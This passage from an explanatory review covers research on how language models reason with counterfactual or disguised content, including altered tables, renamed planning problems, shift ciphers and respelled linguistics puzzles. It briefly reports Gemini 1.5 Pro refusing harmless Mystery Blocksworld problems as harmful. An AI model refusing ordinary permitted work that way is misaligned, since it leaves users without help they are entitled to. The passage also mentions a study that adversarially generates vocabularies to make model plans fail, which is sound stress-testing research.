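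GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1, and the other four models scored between 52 and 56. The same models scored 90% to 93% on IfQA, a test of hypothetical questions with short, fixed answers. The ranking was identical when Claude Sonnet 5 marked the answers instead of GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's marking does not seem to have favoured OpenAI's model.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the faults in answers that scored below 60. "Premise drift", or straying from the imagined situation, affected 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the other models'. Missing or unsupported causal links were more common for every model, at 49% to 70%.

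A model may be able to supply a link that its essay leaves out. The marker credits only what the answer makes explicit, so a concise answer that leaves obvious steps to the reader could lose points. Wang and colleagues also didn't ask matching questions about real events. If the models' explanations of actual history had similar faults, the low scores would reflect how the models write about causes in general, rather than a particular weakness with imagined ones.

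### Tables that contradict the facts

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, did make matching versions. They took a database of football transfers and made a copy in which they swapped facts such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship. They then wrote 214 pairs of questions, one for each version, and told the models to use only the tables. The easiest questions require looking up one row of one table. Others require combining tables, and the hardest also involve steps such as comparing dates or counting. These are some of the scores, with the original tables first and the altered ones second:

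| | One table | Combined tables | Combined tables with further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.4% → 100% | 94.9% → 88.6% | 94.6% → 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% → 100% | 94.9% → 84.8% | 77.0% → 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4% → 96.7% | 89.9% → 69.6% | 66.2% → 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.5% → 68.9% | 78.5% → 35.4% | 40.5% → 31.1% |

GPT-5.4 mini's gap grew from 0 to 10 to 19 points. Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar facts more as the reasoning gets harder. But GPT-5.4 mini was the only one of the ten models whose gap grew at both steps, and for several others the gap was largest on the middle level. This may be partly because the weaker models did so badly on the hardest questions that they had less accuracy to lose. The samples are small, and GPT-5.4 mini's 19-point gap amounts to 14 questions.

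Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that had changed and found that many cited real-world facts. This is good evidence that knowledge interfered in those cases, but they did not count how many errors matched the real facts. They also asked for a short explanation instead of step-by-step working, and step-by-step working had greatly reduced the content effect in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study. A model could avoid the interference by writing a database query, because the query would read only the table.

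### Telling the two failures apart

A nonsense version can help separate poor reasoning from interference by real-world knowledge. Suppose a model correctly judges 90% of believable arguments, 88% of nonsense ones and 55% of unbelievable ones. It can handle the logic without familiar content, so its problem is the conflict with real-world knowledge. If it also scored 55% on the nonsense arguments, it would probably depend on familiar content to reason at all. The comparison works only if each version has the same mix of valid and invalid arguments, which Poddar and colleagues' two groups did not have. Misleading names in planning problems create a similar conflict.

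Nonsense words are less useful for tables, where two specific facts conflict. Researchers can instead ask the question without the table to find out whether the model knows the real answer, then check whether its wrong answers with the table match that fact. Wang and Liu plan to do both. If a model gives the real capital instead of the one in the table, its knowledge has probably interfered. If it gives a third city, it has more likely made a mistake in combining the tables.

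Even when a model's prior knowledge clearly causes its errors on a test, relying on that knowledge may be a sensible habit elsewhere. If a spreadsheet lists Paris as the capital of Spain, this is most likely a mistake, and a useful assistant would point it out. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that content effects may arise because most of what people and models encounter is believable, so using prior knowledge usually improves their inferences. The models may also have learned the habit from human writing.

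Making models ignore what they know can also have drawbacks. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models often relied entirely on stored facts when a question required combining them with a changed fact. Simple additional training to correct this often damaged the stored facts. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compared models on arguments where formal logic and everyday judgement disagree. On these arguments, reasoning models matched everyday judgement much less often than on arguments where the two agree. They also often matched it less than ordinary models that were built on the same base model and wrote a chain of thought.

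## Planning problems with every name replaced

A model can use familiar names in a planning problem to infer things the problem doesn't state. Researchers can remove this help by replacing every meaningful name with another word or a random string, which leaves the logic unchanged. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of simple planning problems but almost none of the renamed versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested on much harder problems in 2026, solved only 6% fewer after renaming. It sometimes worked out which well-known problem had been renamed, which makes its score harder to interpret.

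### A problem with three blocks

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. Suppose block B is on block A, block C stands alone, and the goal is to put A on B.

The state is a list of facts: B is on A, A and C are on the table, B and C are clear (they have nothing on top), and the hand is empty. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To unstack B from A, for example, the hand must be empty, B must be on A, and B must be clear. Afterwards those three facts are false, the hand is holding B, and A is clear.

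The shortest plan has four actions. Here it is with ordinary names, with misleading words and with random strings:

| Plain | Misleading | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack B from A | Feast B from A | wio5amhq7814n006 B A |
| Put down B | Succumb B | kip9uw781pv62umn B |
| Pick up A | Attack A | u64y1a9apusmslxb A |
| Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | j4gv801gnu2it0yj A B |

The facts get new names too. In the misleading version, "B is on A" becomes "B craves A", a clear block has "province", and an empty hand is "harmony". The prompt still includes all the rules, for example that feasting B from A requires harmony, province B and B craving A. Researchers call this kind of renaming obfuscation.

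An ordinary planning program does equally well on all three versions. It finds the actions whose preconditions appear in the current state, works out the state each would produce, and continues until it reaches the goal. It uses names only to check whether two facts are the same, so "province" works as well as "clear". The computer scientist Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs were general.

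### GPT-4 and o1 on Mystery Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned this check into a test for language models. Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and the disguised version is called Mystery Blocksworld. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reported GPT-4's results. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added newer models. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. GPT-4 saw one solved example first, and the others saw none.

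| | Plain | Misleading | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning "should be robust to name change". But people may not meet this standard either. The researchers gave 50 people one plain problem each, and 39 of them (78%) found a valid plan, but nobody was given a disguised problem. Most people would have trouble keeping track of nine random 16-character strings, though a planning program would not. People also reason less accurately about logic problems when the content is unbelievable. Without human scores on the disguised problems, we can't tell how much of GPT-4's drop came from the extra reading difficulty.

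Other evidence suggests that GPT-4 depended on the names, though. The researchers took 50 problems it had failed in each version and gave it a checking program's feedback on the errors in its plans, for up to 15 rounds. It eventually solved 82% of the plain problems but only 10% of the misleading ones. In a later test, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a key explaining that "province" means "clear", "attack" means "pick up", and so on. If lacking this information had been the only problem, its score should have returned to about a third, but it reached only 10%.

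GPT-4 may have had trouble translating the problem, planning, and translating the plan back within one answer. Results from a different prompt support this explanation. When the example showed the state before and after every action and GPT-4 had to write its answer the same way, its score on the misleading version rose from 4.3% to 9%, while its score on the plain version hardly changed, at 35.6%. Valmeekam and colleagues did not consider the improvement significant, but 54 solved problems instead of 26 is more than we would expect by chance. Writing out the states helped GPT-4 with the disguise, although it still failed on most of the problems.

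Misleading words can also cause failures unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld problems on the grounds that responding would be harmful. Its safety filter had flagged them as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words such as "attack" and "pain".

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the first to make much progress on the disguised problems. It solved 94% of 200 problems about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane with plain names, and 52% with random names. It took an average of 40 seconds per Blocksworld problem with plain names, 83 seconds with misleading names and 111 seconds with random strings. It wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable random-string problems impossible, but none of those with plain names. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had limited how long this early version could reason, which may have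 lowered its scores.

o1-preview scored 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings, but some of that difference could come from contamination or formatting. The misleading words had been public since 2022, and the researchers made new random strings because o1 might have trained on the old words. They also changed the format of the prompt for the random version.

### Eight kinds of problem in 2026

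Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder test and updated it in 2026 with newer models. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains (kinds of problem) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while some of the new ones have hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The other domains include running a lift, making sandwiches for children with allergies, and Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a grid.

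Each model got the formal description of the problem, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write a program to search for a plan. A validation program then checked every step of its answer. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. The relative drop is the decrease as a percentage of the plain score:

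| | Plain | Disguised | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Scorpion Maidu, the best of three leading planning programs, solved 234 problems in either version, with up to 30 minutes for each problem. The other two solved 227 and 204. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore beat all three when the names were meaningful and two of them when the names were replaced. It used far more computing power than the planning programs, which each ran on one processor core and often finished within seconds.

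The relative drop is more useful here than the drop in percentage points. GPT-4.1's score fell by 5.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.3, but GPT-4.1 had solved few problems to begin with. It solved none after the names were replaced, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept most of its successes.

Differences of a few problems within a domain mean little, because each model had only one attempt at each problem. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 Blocksworld problems with meaningful names and 39 with random ones. Overall, though, all six models did worse with random names. Several still solved long problems in that form that GPT-4.1 could not solve even with meaningful names.

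Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the models use the meaning of names, but that the best ones can plan without it. This is much stronger evidence of general planning ability than anything from 2023. It also contradicts, at least for the best models, the earlier view that language models can plan only by matching familiar words.

### When the model recognises the problem

Obfuscation hides the names but not the structure. A problem with a grid, something that moves and objects that it can push but not pull looks like Sokoban whatever the words are. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written working and found that it consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains. It never identified the other four. These are the numbers of problems it solved, out of 45 in each domain:

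| Domain | Recognised | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (robots painting tiles) | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | No | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | No | 45 | 44 |

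Recognition matters because a model that identifies Blocksworld can use strategies it learned in training. A well-known one is to put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, which Gemini often did on the plain version. A high score on the disguised version could therefore mean either that the model reasoned from the stated rules or that it recognized Blocksworld and used a strategy it had already learned.

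Corrêa and colleagues reply that Gemini also did well in the four domains it did not recognise. Disguising the problems reduced the number it solved by only one to four in each of these domains, from 141 to 134 in total. In the domains it recognised, the total also fell by seven, from 104 to 97. Recognition can't explain the 134 successes unless the model recognised those four domains without writing it down.

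This is a good answer for the unrecognised domains, but recognition may still have helped a lot in the others. The results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 suggest that it did, because disguise hurt them most in the four domains that Gemini recognised, while Gemini lost little there. In those domains, GPT-5 fell from 73 solved problems to 43 and DeepSeek-R1 from 50 to 12, relative drops of 41% and 76%. In the other four, they dropped by only 17% and 24%. Gemini dropped by 7% in the domains it recognised and 5% in the others.

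One explanation is that models know more about famous problems such as Blocksworld and Sokoban, so they lose more when the names are replaced, and that Gemini recovered this knowledge by working out what the problems were. Another is that Gemini is better at handling unfamiliar names in harder domains. Corrêa and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 recognised any of the problems, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

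Gemini also used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536. Part of this increase may come from writing out random strings, which usually take several tokens each. Gemini may therefore have lost some of the 14 problems because it ran out of tokens, rather than because it couldn't solve them. But the small drop in its score understates how much the names helped, because the model had to do more work to get nearly the same result.

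### Blocks without blocks

Researchers can make a problem harder to recognize by changing its whole description. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues rewrote Blocksworld as a puzzle about a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The table became a "root node", the hand became a "transfer node", and a tower of blocks became a chain of points. Instead of unstacking a block, the model had to detach the last point in a chain. The prompt contained nothing about blocks, towers or hands, but every move corresponded to one in the original.

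Gemini 3 Pro could still solve large problems in this form. In one series, the number of blocks it had to find and stack rose from 4 to 220. With the ordinary description, it produced the shortest possible plans for some problems with more than 100 such blocks. With the graph description, it began to fail occasionally at about 90 and failed consistently above 150. In another series, where the height and number of the towers also increased, it made mistakes earlier with the graph description than with the ordinary one but solved some larger problems.

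Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemini was reasoning about the structure and not relying on memorised facts about blocks. They attribute the earlier failures to the unfamiliar description. Their test is a useful addition to random names because it replaces one meaningful description with another, so it depends less on coping with meaningless strings. However, a model could still recognise the graph puzzle as Blocksworld in another form. Its written working might not reveal this because, as the researchers point out, Google's public interface shows only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. The same limitation may apply to the four domains that Gemini apparently failed to recognise in the previous study.

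### Replacing the names a few at a time

If meaningful names help, replacing more of them should make a problem harder. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested this. They took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names of facts and actions with meaningless ones. The problems were otherwise identical at every level:

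| Names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model from Alibaba that is not a reasoning model and was by then far behind the leading ones. The prompt instructed it to reason through the problem but return only the plan, so it could not write out its working. It always produced an answer, and its additional failures came from badly formed actions and actions whose preconditions were not met.

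Its relative drop of 41% matches DeepSeek-R1's, but it was given much easier problems. Debnath and colleagues chose them from a set that a simple search program could solve in at most 12 steps, and half of that set needed four steps or fewer. DeepSeek-R1 was tested on far longer problems, in which the objects were disguised as well as the facts and actions. The similar percentages therefore don't mean that the two models coped equally well with new names.

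With only 40 problems, the small differences in the table are uncertain. The rise from 37.5% to 40% is one extra problem. The fall from 27 solved problems to 16 is more convincing, especially because the problems were the same. However, in a separate test with different problems for each version, the same model solved 30% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of fully renamed ones. This shows that the choice of problems can matter as much as the names, though it doesn't refute the main result.

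Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the vocabulary. Their design kept the number of steps and the logic the same. But meaningless names may also be harder to copy accurately, and a mistyped action counts as a failure even if the model had the right plan. Counting copying errors separately would help distinguish the two problems.

### Real words and random strings

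Replacing a name with a random string removes its useful meaning without adding a misleading one. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, compared different kinds of replacement in 35 games, including chess and draughts. They gave four models the rules of each game in a formal language and a sequence of five moves, and asked for the resulting position. The models did not have to choose moves, so the task tested applying rules rather than planning.

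The replacements were random strings of five to eight characters, numbered placeholders such as "term1" and "term2", or ordinary nouns such as "chair" and "forest". These are the average percentages of completely correct positions:

| | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
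| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

All four models did worst with nouns. They also did better with random strings than with nouns on a score that gives credit for partly correct positions. Świechowski and colleagues think the nouns' real meanings conflicted with their roles in the game. They suggest that placeholders have a different disadvantage, because names like "term17" and "term71" are easy to confuse.

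"Conflict" may be too strong a word, because the nouns were supposed to be neutral. A rule about moving a "chair" into a "forest" doesn't contradict any fact, but it may trigger irrelevant associations. Meaningful names caused this kind of interference in a game about farmers, where the written rules left out two restrictions that common sense would suggest. The models applied these restrictions anyway and got the wrong positions, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the omissions when asked directly.

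The names also mattered more over longer sequences. With placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was about 9 percentage points after one move and 18 after ten. A model that occasionally confuses two names has more chances to do so in a longer sequence, and one mistake can make every later position wrong.

### Why the drops differ so much

These studies disagree partly because they tested different models. GPT-4 and Qwen 2.5-72B had little or no room to work out a plan before answering, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could write tens of thousands of tokens. A model with that much space can list what each string does, track the state after every action and correct its mistakes. But reasoning models can still do much worse when the names are replaced, as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did.

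Gemini 2.5 Pro allows a more direct comparison because it took both the planning test and the game test. With random strings as names, its relative drop was 12% on each, although the planning test required finding a plan and the game test only required following moves. With nouns, its drop on the game test was 29%. The choice of replacement names therefore seems to have mattered more than the difference between the tasks, though this is weak evidence because it comes from a single model.

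The game results are harder to reconcile with those from Mystery Blocksworld, where o1-preview did better with misleading words than with random strings. Contamination or the change of format may explain the difference. The random strings in Mystery Blocksworld were also at least twice as long as those in the games, so they were probably harder to copy and keep apart.

The misleading words in Mystery Blocksworld may also have been less confusing than they look, because their grammar fits their roles. "Attack" is something one can do to an object, and "craves" relates one object to another. A noun such as "chair" would give no such hint as the name of a move. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but one could easily do so by giving the same model the same problems with verbs, nouns and random strings of equal length as the names.

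Averaging a model's results over arbitrary replacement words would not show how badly the worst words could affect it. To search for such words, *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one language model to invent deceptive vocabularies that make another model's plans fail.

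## Ciphers and rewritten spelling

Renaming a planning problem replaces whole words, but other experiments change individual letters, using a simple cipher or a new spelling for a real language. In 2023 GPT-4 could usually decode a message whose letters had been shifted one or three places along the alphabet, but almost never one shifted two places. In a 2025 study of puzzles about unfamiliar languages, the best score fell by about 11 points when researchers rewrote the spelling. Part of such a drop may have little to do with reasoning, because unusual strings also produce unusual tokens.

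### A shift of 13 and a shift of 2

In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter forward the same number of places in the alphabet, continuing from *z* to *a*. With a shift of 2, *time* becomes *vkog*, and with a shift of 13, it becomes *gvzr*. The reader decodes the message by moving each letter back the same number of places.

The procedure for a shift cipher is the same for every shift, though smaller shifts take less counting. But some shifts are much more common online. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, so many explanations of ciphers use it too, and a shift of 1 is the simplest example. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that these three were the most common shifts in a large public collection of web text. Rot-13 was about 60 times as common as a shift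 of 2.

They then took 100 sentences from a news site, encoded each with every shift from 1 to 25, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. The prompt stated the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

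GPT-4's wrong answers on the rare shifts were far from correct. Correcting an answer would have taken an average of about 68 single-letter changes with a shift of 10, compared with 3.4 with a shift of 13. Some answers were famous quotations unrelated to the message, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

Decoding a shift of 2 can hardly be harder than decoding a shift of 3, so difficulty doesn't explain this gap. McCoy and colleagues counted the shifts in their collection to find which were rarer. Their count isn't a perfect guide to GPT-4's training data, since rot-13 was by far the most common shift in the collection but only GPT-4's third best. Even so, the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 had learned which letter stands for which in three particular ciphers and could not apply the general procedure, at least when it had to answer immediately.

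McCoy and colleagues found similar gaps in other tasks. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which web pages mention about equally often, so a general difficulty with reversing probably doesn't explain the gap for words.

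### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

McCoy and colleagues had predicted these results from the way language models learn. A model trained to predict the next word should do better on tasks that are common in its training text, because it gets more practice at them. It should also favour probable sequences of words, even in a task like decoding, where only one answer is correct.

The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an output, such as a decoded message, given an input, such as the coded one:

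$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first term on the right measures how well the output fits the code, and the second measures how likely the output is as text. For someone who has mastered the cipher, the first term is zero for every output except the correct one, so the second term makes no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some weight to near misses, so the second term can affect which output it chooses. McCoy and colleagues don't assume that a model performs this calculation, only that its behaviour should resemble the result.

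One test sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13, *owl* is *bjy* and *own* is *bja*. Suppose a model treats *bjy* as 100 times more likely to stand for *owl* than for *own*, but treats "own" as 10,000 times more likely than "owl" to end the sentence. Together, these odds favour "own" by 100 to 1, and GPT-4 did write "own". In such sentences, both models replaced the odd word with the more natural one more often than they decoded the whole sentence correctly.

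McCoy and colleagues also compared three sets of 100 sentences that differed in probability. The first set contained original news sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they replaced some words with unlikely ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). For the third, they shuffled the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences from rot-13 but only 13% of the least probable. Probability mattered less when the sentence was the input rather than the output. When GPT-4 had to encode the sentences, its accuracy fell only from 21% to 11%.

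A preference for likely words is often useful, for example when a message contains a typing error. People probably have it too, and might also misread "owl" as "own" in a coded message. But the experiments did not test people, so we don't know how far their accuracy would fall on shuffled sentences.

### Reasoning models and later cipher tests

A follow-up by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1-preview. The model decoded 92% of the most probable rot-13 sentences and 47% of the least probable. It did nearly as well on shuffled nonsense as GPT-4 had done on ordinary news, but probability still had a large effect.

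The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared with o1-preview, which did about equally well on common and rare variants in the original versions of five tasks, including decoding shifts of 13 and 12. Because many of these scores were close to 100%, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1-preview again sorted the list better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the sentences were less probable, it again decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12.

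A model can use more reasoning on one version of a task than another even when its accuracy is nearly the same. o1-preview was always right when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and right 99.9% of the time with the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used more tokens to decode a shift of 12 than a shift of 13, and more on improbable answers than on probable ones. The extra tokens on improbable answers may be sensible, because a decoder that produces nonsense has usually made a mistake. Unfamiliarity better explains the extra tokens for the shift of 12, which is rarer, because the answers for the two shifts were equally probable.

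Several later studies also use ciphers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) varies both the shift and the kind of text, using English words and random non-words. Anyone can generate new examples, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. *CipherBank* (2025) includes harder ciphers, such as the Vigenère cipher, in which a keyword changes the shift from letter to letter. All the models tested made many errors when decoding names encrypted with this cipher. Names are a good test of exact decoding because a model can rarely guess them from the rest of the sentence.

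*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) tested small models from Google and Meta by having them choose a cipher shift for random strings of letters. No shift is more plausible than another for a random string, so a consistent preference must come from the model rather than the text. The test measures a model's bias towards certain shifts separately from its ability to decode them.

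### Working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language

In a shift cipher, the prompt states the rule. In a linguistics olympiad, a competition for school students, contestants have to find the rules themselves. They get some words or sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and have to work out enough of the grammar to translate new ones. Here is a miniature example in Turkish:

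| Word | Meaning | Longer word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ev* | house | *evsiz* | homeless |
| *tuz* | salt | *tuzsuz* | saltless |
| *son* | end | ? | endless |

The ending means "without", and its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word. The solver has to decide whether *son* takes *-siz*, like *ev*, or *-suz*, like *tuz*. We round our lips to say *o* and *u* but not *e* and *i*, so *son* probably takes *-suz*. The answer is *sonsuz*.

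In 2024 Andrew Bean and colleagues turned 90 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad into LingOly, a test with 1,133 questions. Organisers of these contests choose mostly little-known languages so that nobody starts with an advantage. But a language model's training data may include a good deal of text in a language that British teenagers have never seen, and a solver who knows the language can answer without looking at the examples, as anyone who knows Turkish can write *sonsuz*.

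To see how much a model already knew, Bean and colleagues also asked the questions without the example translations. A model that relied only on the puzzle would have to guess. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran this check on 82 puzzles from the same olympiad, and GPT-4o still answered 8% of the questions correctly. For instance, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh with no Welsh in the prompt. *UNVEILING* (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) used a similar check to decide which puzzles to keep, and discarded 22 of the 45 taken from LingOly.

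The 8% probably understates how much GPT-4o's knowledge helped. A model that only partly knows a language might fail to translate a sentence unaided but succeed when the examples help it recall the vocabulary.

The puzzles o1 solved also suggest that knowledge helped. Majmudar and Filatova (2025) found in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* that it solved 19 of the LingOly puzzles perfectly, mainly in languages with plenty of text online, such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish. On a puzzle in Afrihili, an invented language with very few texts, contestants averaged 89% and o1 scored 48%. However, 15 of the 19 puzzles were from the three easier levels of the contest, so their difficulty may have mattered as much as the language. Separating the two effects requires testing a model on the same puzzle with and without a recognisable language.

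### The same language in a new spelling

Khouja and colleagues made such pairs by rewriting the spelling of each language without changing its grammar. They also removed clues such as the language's name, which they replaced with "Language X".

Swapping letters at random could make a puzzle unsolvable. In the Turkish example, the solver needs to see that *o* and *u* belong together. The researchers therefore wrote a separate set of rules for each puzzle. For Turkish, the vowels form four pairs, *e* and *i*, *o* and *u*, *ö* and *ü*, and *a* and *ı*, and a new spelling may exchange whole pairs but not split them. Suppose that *e* and *i* become *o* and *u*, that *o* and *u* become *ö* and *ü*, and that the consonants change places too:

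| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| house, homeless | *ev*, *evsiz* | *oz*, *oztun* |
| salt, saltless | *tuz*, *tuzsuz* | *vün*, *vüntün* |
| end, endless | *son*, ? | *tös*, ? |

The ending is now *-tun* or *-tün*. Since *ö* goes with *ü*, the answer is *töstün*. The steps are the same as before, but remembering the word *sonsuz* no longer helps. The rules also preserve words that solvers need to recognise. In a puzzle about Taa, a language of southern Africa, many contestants got started by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box".

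The researchers made up to six new spellings of each puzzle, giving 6,995 questions including the originals. They gave no credit for partly correct answers, because a model can often get most of a word right by copying it from the examples. The highest score on the original puzzles was about 59%. On the rewritten ones it was about 48%, achieved by GPT-5, which scored 81% on the easiest and 31% on the hardest. Extended reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the rewritten puzzles from 30% to 44%.

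Khouja and colleagues also report a stricter score that counts only a model's worst result among the versions of each question. GPT-5 falls to 29% on this measure, which they take as a sign of brittle reasoning. But any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will score lower on its worst attempts than on average, even if the spelling doesn't affect it. Giving a model the same version several times would show how much of the fall comes from ordinary inconsistency.

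Several results suggest that knowledge of the languages caused much of the gap. Without the examples, GPT-4o scored 8% in the original spelling and 2% in the new ones. Scores fell furthest for some widely spoken languages, by 57 to 59 points for puzzles in Italian, Japanese and Finnish. On the harder levels, the gap tended to be larger for languages with more speakers.

Memorised solutions can't explain the whole gap. Khouja and colleagues obtained five puzzles from the 2025 contest before they appeared online, so the models had never seen them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 25% on the originals and 20% on the rewritten versions, and GPT-4o scored 16% and 9%. The models may still have known something about the languages.

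### How people coped with the new spellings

Rewritten words may also just look stranger and be harder to work with. To estimate this effect, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people one puzzle each, half in the original spelling and half in a new one. The participants spoke only English, so most had little knowledge of the puzzle languages that a new spelling could hide. They averaged 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the rewritten puzzles, a drop of 5.7 points.

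The study reports the models' average drop on the same six puzzles as 12.8 points in one place and 8.6 in another, both larger than the human drop. But the reasoning models alone lost only 5.8 points, about the same as people, so the unfamiliar spelling could account for their entire drop on these puzzles.

This doesn't settle the question for the other puzzles. Khouja and colleagues chose languages that participants could not usefully look up in Google Translate, such as Kabyle and Warlpiri. The models probably knew little of these languages either, so the new spellings would have hidden less useful knowledge than in Italian or Japanese. The people also found the puzzles very hard, although the organisers had written them for 10- to 14-year-olds. Guessing would have earned about 9%, and only half the participants scored above that, so their scores had little room to fall. Those given the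 new spellings also seem to have spent less time on the puzzles, perhaps because the words looked more daunting.

### Unusual letters and unusual tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, not letters. The word *time* is probably a single token, while *gvzr* probably breaks into several pieces that rarely occur together. To decode *gvzr*, the model has to identify the letters in each piece. A low score could therefore mean that the model had trouble identifying the letters, even if it could have applied the rule to them once they were identified.

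McCoy and colleagues tested whether their models could identify the letters inside tokens by asking them to spell 1,000 single-token words. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% correctly and GPT-4 spelled 99.9%. The test covered only whole words, not the fragments that make up a coded message.

The comparison between shifts is stronger evidence. Text with a shift of 2 looks as strange as text with a shift of 3 and presumably breaks into equally odd tokens, but GPT-4 could decode only one of them. Tokens are also unlikely to explain why models do better when the answer is more probable. McCoy and colleagues made sentences less probable by replacing words with others that had the same number of letters and tokens. They also checked that the coded messages were about equally improbable in all three sets.

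Khouja and colleagues tested the effect of tokens directly, using Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model from the company Cohere. In one version they put a dash between all the letters of the unfamiliar language, and in another they made each letter a separate token. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Usual tokens | Dashes | One token per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original spelling | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
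| Rewritten spelling | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |

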